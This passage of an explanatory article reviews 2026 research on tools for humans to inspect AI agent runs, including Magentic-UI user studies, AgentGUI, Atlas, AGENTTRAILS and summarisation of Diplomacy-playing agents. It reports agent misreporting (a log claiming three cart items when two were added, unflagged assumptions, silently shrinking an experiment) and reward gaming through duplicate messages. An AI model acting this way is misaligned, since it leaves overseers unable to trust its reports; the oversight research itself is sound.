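| Find all the appetisers with tuna on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

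The errors were small but changed the result. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In the pizza task, one participant believed a log that listed three added items, although the agent had added only two to the cart. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

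Some errors depended on details the user had not specified. Aquarium prices varied by day, and the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents could get a different price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one of them because Magentic-UI flagged it. Participants also found the display repetitive and had trouble following it again after turning to something else.

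The second study tested three shorter formats on tasks the agent had already finished. Participants decided whether the agent's answer was correct. Eight of them had taken part in the first study.

| Format | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
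| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Two-thirds of the answers were wrong, so someone who rejected every answer would have done better than people with the flowchart (57% overall) or the linked text (63%). Each format had its own three tasks, so task differences may explain part of the gap.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this mistake because a box labelled "find ticket price" looks the same whether the agent found the right price or the wrong one. Participants still wanted to see the process, and some found the list of requirements hard to follow without it.

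### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record. The new display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item led to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

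Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the old one, a difference too small to show an improvement. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and accepted two more right answers with the new one. The new display therefore did not help them catch more errors.

When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Even this advantage is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes no difference.

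The new display also changed how confident people were, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Judgement | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the old display, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than those who accepted a correct one. This difference disappeared with the new display, so low confidence no longer gave them a reason to look again. There were only 11 wrongly accepted answers for each display, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

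Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. The researchers wrote the lists by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly recorded it as met. A display built this way repeats the agent's errors and makes them more convincing. They also note that participants could use the browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays. Some participants doubted that they would check so carefully in everyday life.

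### Finding a detail and judging a result

Two other systems organise much longer runs. One, *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), is a dashboard for people who supervise several agents at once. It shows each agent as a worker at a desk. For each agent, it provides a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls and their results, a timeline of how the agent spent its time, a list of commands, and previews of its files. Eight people each examined one run in AgentGUI and another in the agent software's own dashboard. They answered 14 or 15 questions per run on topics such as the files the agent had produced and the time it had spent.

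*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific research that shows an agent's run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and each turn is a node. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its recorded reasons. A second view arranges the papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings as a list, timeline, table, graph, set of clusters or two-axis plot. Users can move from a finding to the decision behind it and back to the goal.

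Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions of their own, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each. Participants had roughly 20 minutes to review each run.

| Interface | Measured results | Self-reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned Magentic-UI | 77% correct, against 73%; 221 seconds per answer, against 233 | Confidence 4.6 out of 7, against 4.2 |
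| AgentGUI | 93% correct, against 80%; 90 seconds per question, against 145 | Less mental demand, effort and frustration |
| Atlas | None on accuracy | Clarity of decisions 6.0, against 3.8; workload 8.8 out of 20, against 12.0 |

AgentGUI's results show that people can look things up faster with a better layout. A low score of 50% with the older dashboard widened the accuracy gap, and if it came from one participant, the other seven averaged about 84%. More importantly, participants knew from the questions what to look for, and the researchers told them where to find it. The warehouse manager has no such help. If a week of logs is missing and nothing in the report indicates this, the manager has no reason to ask how the agent dealt with it.

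Atlas is meant to help people discover what to ask about. The tree made abandoned directions visible. The ordinary workspace contained them too, but participants had trouble finding them in the long text. Eight participants treated these directions as ideas they could return to. Three preferred the ordinary workspace for keeping track of their place.

The study did not test whether participants understood the runs correctly, so it is unclear whether Atlas improves understanding. Its ratings were high, but high ratings often don't mean better performance. The redesigned Magentic-UI, for example, raised users' confidence without improving error detection. The best evidence that Atlas can correct a misunderstanding comes from one of six people who used it for about a week after the study. The chat summary had led this person to think that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that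 the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

Small details can be decisive, as Suh and colleagues found in interviews they held before building Atlas. One researcher discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another caught a single faulty condition in the code that had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

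### Which output came from which step

To trace such an error, a user has to know which results depend on it. A log lists steps in the order they happened, but a step may use a file from fifty steps earlier and have nothing to do with the step just before it. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that turns the log into a graph of these dependencies. Each node is either a tool call or a piece of data, such as a file or a number. Arrows run from each call to the data it produced, and from the data to later calls that used it.

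The program builds the graph after the run has ended:

1. It extracts identifying details, such as file names and web addresses, from the result of each tool call.
2. If one of these details appears in the input of a later call, it draws an arrow from the data to that call.
3. It lists weaker signs of a connection, such as a shared value or column name, as possible arrows.
4. A language model reviews the draft and suggests changes. The program accepts only changes that refer to existing nodes and never make a step depend on a later one.

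Exact matches remain distinguishable from the language model's suggestions, so a user can see which arrows need checking.

Suppose the warehouse agent downloads the October logs at step 3, combines them into a table at step 40 and calculates the average delay at step 61. The manager can follow the arrows back from the average to the table and then to the logs, and see that one week is missing. They can also follow the arrows forwards to every chart that used the incomplete table. In one of Wu and colleagues' own examples, a physics calculation, several constants feed into an intermediate value, which feeds into two separate energy calculations.

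The graph can still miss dependencies. If a tool call names only the script it runs, matching file names will not show which data the script read. An arrow shows that a step used some data, but not whether it used the data correctly. Wu and colleagues have marked the 234 correct arrows in ten runs by hand and describe their first results as promising. They have not yet tested whether the graphs help people understand a run.

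The program can also combine graphs from several runs by merging steps that use similar tools and data. In an example from genetics, the highest-scoring of three runs went almost straight from the data to the final analysis, while the other two took detours. Steps that recur across many runs partly describe the agent's policy.

### Summaries of summaries

Someone who wants to know how an agent behaves across hundreds of runs cannot inspect each one. The records are also too long for a language model to read at once, so developers often summarise them in stages, as SySLLM does with long games. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to study how language-model agents changed as they learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. Their program grouped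 the games into batches from successive stages of training:

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise one game | About 50,000 tokens | About 10,000 tokens |
| Merge the 36 summaries in a batch | About 360,000 tokens | About 10,000 tokens |
| Compare 50 batch summaries | About 500,000 tokens | 14 hypotheses about how behaviour changed |

The 36 games in a batch contain about 1.8 million tokens, so the batch summary is 180 times shorter. It has room for an average of about 280 tokens per game, roughly a long paragraph.

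Later stages cannot recover a detail that the first stage drops, because they receive only the earlier summaries. Suppose two games are identical except that the agent breaks a promise in one. If the first stage leaves out the broken promise, both games could get the same summary, and no later stage could tell them apart. A later model might still mention a broken promise, but only as a guess.

Rare behaviour is the most likely to be left out. If the first stage mentions a behaviour 20% of the time, something the agent does in all 36 games will appear in about seven summaries, but something it does in only one game has a 20% chance of appearing at all.

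Yan and colleagues also passed the full text through another language model and recorded which of that model's internal features responded. This revealed behaviour largely absent from their summaries, including agents playing the role of Napoleon, issuing ultimatums and correcting themselves mid-thought. The summaries were better at identifying broad trends, such as alliances against Germany and fewer mistakes with tools.

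The second method also showed that agents had begun to send duplicate messages, which earned a small reward, and to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A summariser could easily leave out this kind of behaviour, since shortening a text usually means removing repetition.

Three developers of the game environment judged the hypotheses from the summaries helpful 90% of the time. In another study, 32 people tried to tell which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Only one of the six hypotheses from summaries improved their accuracy, compared with seven of twelve from the second method. The excerpts were only 250 tokens long, which put hypotheses about long-term strategy at a disadvantage.

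For each hypothesis from the summaries, the program also collected passages from the original games. Readers can use such passages to check what a summary includes, but they have to read the full records to find out what it omits.

A single run can lose information in the same way. Yang and colleagues point out that when work spans several sessions, an agent starting a new session relies on notes from earlier ones. If the warehouse agent's first notes do not mention the missing week, an agent working only from those notes in a later session cannot include it in the closing report. FaithDetector would also miss the gap if it received only the notes and the final session's log, because the report would agree with both.
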